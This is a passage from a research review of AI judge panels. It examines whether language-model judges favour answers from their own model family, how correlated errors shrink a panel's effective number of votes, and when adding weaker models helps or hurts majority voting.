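lift(*f*) = *P*(*f*, *f*) − (1/3) × Σⱼ *P*(*j*, *f*),

where the sum runs over the three judges from other families. Like Answer Rank Bias, this compares different judges on the same answers.

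| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average lift was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Answer quality distorts the more obvious measure, which compares each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. By that measure, Qwen's bias is 16.0 points and Yi's is −0.4, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

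The average lift is larger than the amount by which a judge favors its own family, because support in each comparison adds up to 100% and any extra support for one family is taken from the others. On average, families received 55.1% support from their own judge, about five points above an even split, and 48.3% from the other judges, nearly two points below.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much a bloc matters when two answers are equally good, treating average support as the probability of a vote. If one of three judges shares a family with an answer and supports it 55% of the time, while the other two are neutral, the answer wins 52.5% of the time. If all three judges share its family and each supports it 55% of the time, it wins 57.5% of the time if they vote independently, or 55% if they always vote alike. The bloc in the five-agent example is therefore an extreme case,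 because its members always favored their own model.

The true preference might be stronger than the measured lift, because judges changed their choice with the order of the answers in 55.4% of pairs, and each of these pairs counts as half a win for each side. Among pairs where the judge was consistent, the average lift was 21.1 points. But some judges were consistent far more often than others, so those pairs are not a fair sample.

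Differences in quality don't seem to explain the lift. It remained after the researchers controlled for answer length, style and estimated quality, and after they added two human readers' verdicts on a subset of the pairs. The human check is limited because the readers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Familiarity accounts for more of the preference for a judge's own family. Text from that family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the statistical effect of belonging to the same family by 61%, though the effect remained significant. This does not show that familiarity caused the preference, because something else could make a text both more predictable to a judge and more highly rated.

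*Who Judges Matters* also reports that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from a balanced panel, which had one judge per family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Any change of judges alters some verdicts, so not all of this difference is favoritism. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

Other studies have checked their own judges for family preference, with mixed results. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a Llama judge favored smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that neither a GPT judge nor a Gemini judge consistently favored its own family. As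 a precaution, it used the lower of the two judges' scores for each example, so neither judge could raise a score alone.

### Judges that showed no such preference

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested for family preference in a different task. They inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 scientific papers and had twelve AI systems review the copies. A panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then decided whether a review had found each inserted error. Eight of the reviewing systems used models from a single family, so each had one judge from its own family and two from others.

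On the astrophysics papers, judges credited reviews from their own model family with 1.37 percentage points fewer detections than the other two judges did (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 2.41 fewer), the opposite of what self-preference would produce. On the machine-learning papers, the difference was in the same direction but only 0.17 points, and not statistically significant.

The task probably explains much of the contrast with *Who Judges Matters*. The judges had a description of each inserted error and only needed to check whether the review mentioned it, not rate the review's quality, so a liking for its style had little influence. Correlations between the judges' verdicts ranged from 0.90 to 0.93.

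Such close agreement could also hide a preference, since a judge has little opportunity to favor anyone when the correct verdict is obvious. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where the judges split two to one. When only one judge credited a detection, that judge would come from the reviewer's own family a third of the time by chance, and more often if judges favored their own. The actual shares were below a third, at 16.9% of 65 cases for astrophysics and 24.3% of 70 for machine learning, so the judges did not favor their own family even in doubtful cases.

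The two studies also used different judges. *Who Judges Matters* tested older open models, and newer commercial ones might be less partial. *CAREBench* (2026) makes this explanation less likely. It had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge whether replies about child safety were acceptable, a question with no answer key. After controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, it found that the judges were modestly more lenient toward their own family, but not enough to substantially change how the models compared.

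The same researchers could use their own data to test whether the task explains the difference. In another part of the peer-review study, a panel decided whether other criticisms in the reviews were justified, again without an answer key. The judges' verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. If the task does explain the difference, these verdicts should show family preference.

Most votes on candidate answers are closer to the task in *Who Judges Matters*, because agents usually decide which answer is better. If a list of specific facts or requirements exists, a developer could make voting more like error detection by asking agents to check each answer against it.

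### Families that learn from each other

Models from different developers can still be related. One company may build on another's open model, or train a model on text that another company's model generated. A panel of models from five developers could therefore include one that was trained on another's output. *Who Judges Matters* cites work by Li and colleagues on "preference leakage", a problem that arises when the judge overlaps with the source of a model's synthetic training data.

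*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) provides indirect evidence from models that process both images and text. Nine of the twelve possible preferences among four Qwen-based models were positive, compared with six expected by chance. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, also tended to favor two successors that inherited much of its training process. The researchers suggest that this inheritance explains the preference, but they did not test this by varying the training.

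If word probabilities are available, a panel's designer can measure the perplexity of each candidate's text for each voter instead of relying on brand names. This would reveal pairs in which one model's text is unusually predictable to the other, whether the cause is a shared developer, base model or training data.

### Why different families are not independent voters

Family preference makes judges from different families disagree about which answer is best. Judges can also agree on the wrong answer, and a balanced mix of families does not prevent this.

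Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge's label as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

The correlation between two judges' errors is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's. The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391. To see what this costs, suppose each vote has the same variance *v* and each pair of votes has the same correlation *r*. The average of *k* votes then has variance

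*v* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n*(eff) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges are worth 1.68 votes and five are worth 1.95. The limit for a panel of any size is 1/0.391, or about 2.56 votes.

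The 2.18 figure measures how much the panel's average vote varies, not its accuracy. Kohli estimated the loss of accuracy separately by simulating judges that had the same individual error rates but voted independently on items of similar difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if they had voted independently.

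Even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity is not the main reason the number is low. The result is not limited to sentence pairs, since the judges were worth 1.99 votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two replies. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors on the sentence pairs slightly more alike and reduced their effective number of votes to 1.94.

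Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them. The correlation was 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.109.

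Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. The smaller panel accounts for some of this drop, since seven judges with the original correlation would have an effective number of 2.09. The rest occurred because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

None of this is favoritism, because the judges in the sentence task were not choosing between answers written by models. Conversely, the family lift in *Who Judges Matters* measures only differences between judges, so a mistake that every judge makes cancels out. A panel can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

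Self-exclusion doesn't prevent shared errors either. If three agents from different families all wrongly calculate 42, each can't vote for its own solution but can still vote for another agent's solution that ends in 42. Every vote is then sincere and goes to a family other than the voter's own.

Models from the same family may still be especially poor at correcting one another. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges misleading cues, such as a claim that most people favored a certain option, then had a second model check the verdict. A checker from the same family recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy. Checkers from other families were more promising, but the best choice depended on the type of cue. This is a reason to include other families, even though their votes are not fully independent.

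### Training judges toward the group

Developers can also try to reduce self-preference by training the voters. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Genii, a method that trains a group of models on one another's responses without human labels.

Each model in turn answers a question several times, and the other models answer it too. In the "poll", a separate program measures how similar in meaning each response is to the other models' responses, so the models don't vote on quality. The closest response becomes a good example and the furthest a bad example. All the models are then trained to produce responses like the good example more often.

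Liu and colleagues tested one group of models from three families and another of three Qwen models. The table shows each model's harmful rate, defined as in the answer-key test and averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Training group | Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three families | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Three families | Gemma-2-9B | 39.8% | 34.7% |
| Three families | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 50.6% |
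| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-3B | 35.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.3% | 36.1% |

The average fell for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell further when the model trained with others from its own family than with models from other families, so a mix of families was evidently not necessary. Llama became less accurate on two of five tests of general judging ability, and the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 21.4% to 31.1% on one set of questions, although the paper describes the improvements as consistent.

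Genii may also have a drawback for voting panels, because models trained toward the group's typical response may become less partial to their own answers while making more of the same mistakes. If most of the group gives the same wrong answer, the training rewards it. Lower harmful rates do not rule this out, so a developer would also need to compare the correlation between the models' errors before and after training. The experiments used only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

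### The cost of weaker voters

A developer who wants more families on a panel may have to give votes to weaker models. Suppose one agent judges correctly 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is correct only 79.2% of the time, so the strong agent would do better alone. The two weaker agents would each need to be right more than 75% of the time to improve the result, and even more often if the agents tended to make the same mistakes.

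Kohli's results show that this can happen with real models:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first task, removing any one of six judges improved the panel's accuracy. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made almost no difference, even though Kohli used the correct answers to calculate the weights.

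Relying on a single judge is riskier than it looks from these figures, because the best judge was only known afterwards. Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SNLI. A developer who picked one of the nine at random for MNLI would have got 67.5% on average, 4.5 points below the panel. Chen and colleagues' four-model panel, described in the first section, beat its best member, partly because different models led on different tasks. Mixing families therefore makes most sense when the developer doesn't know which model is best for the question and the available models are similarly strong.

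Model families can differ greatly in strength. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had inserted into astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. More detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3%, so some apparent weakness may come from the prompt.

A weaker family can contribute an answer without getting a vote. This does little harm if the voters can recognize a poor answer, and it helps when that family alone finds the right one. To decide which families should vote, a developer can compare the panel's accuracy with and without each voter on questions with known answers. In Kohli's tests, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of votes, but measuring small differences in accuracy takes more. Even with 1,000 items, the 1.3-point gain in the panel's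 accuracy from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.6 points.
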